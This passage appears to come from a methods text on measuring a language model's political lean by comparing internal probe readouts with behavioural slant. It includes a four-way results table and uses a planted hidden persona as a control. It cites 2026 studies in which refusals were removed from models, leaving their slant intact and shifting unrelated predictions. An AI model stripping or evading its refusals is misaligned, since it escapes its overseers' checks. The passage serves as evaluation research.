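The hidden persona is more useful as a control. A researcher can use it to give the model a known leaning, then check whether the probe detects that leaning and whether the model's behaviour on the task changes.

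Removing a model's refusals does not reliably reveal what it was withholding, because the altered model can keep its slant and its unrelated decisions can change. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, found that one Qwen model without refusals still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found that removing refusals made two models 7 to 12 percentage points more likely to predict a rising share price, a task that the originals had never refused.

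### Four possible results

In the table below, a readout counts as present if it still favours a side after the checks for artefacts and stability. Behaviour counts as present if the model's answers shift towards a side in a task that doesn't ask for its opinion.

| Internal readout | Behaviour elsewhere | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | If both favour the same side issue by issue, this is good evidence that the model favours that side, at least under the persona tested. If they favour opposite sides, the probe is probably measuring something else. |
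| Present | Absent | The model represents something political, but nothing shows that it affects decisions. The probe may be detecting knowledge or wording, the lean may affect only some kinds of request, or the task may be too insensitive. |
| Absent | Present | The model's behaviour is slanted, whatever the probe finds. The probe may have missed a lean, or the slant may come from a trained rule, the wording of the task or accommodation of the user. |
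| Absent | Absent | There is no evidence of a lean. This counts in favour of neutrality only if both tests detect a lean that the researcher has planted. |
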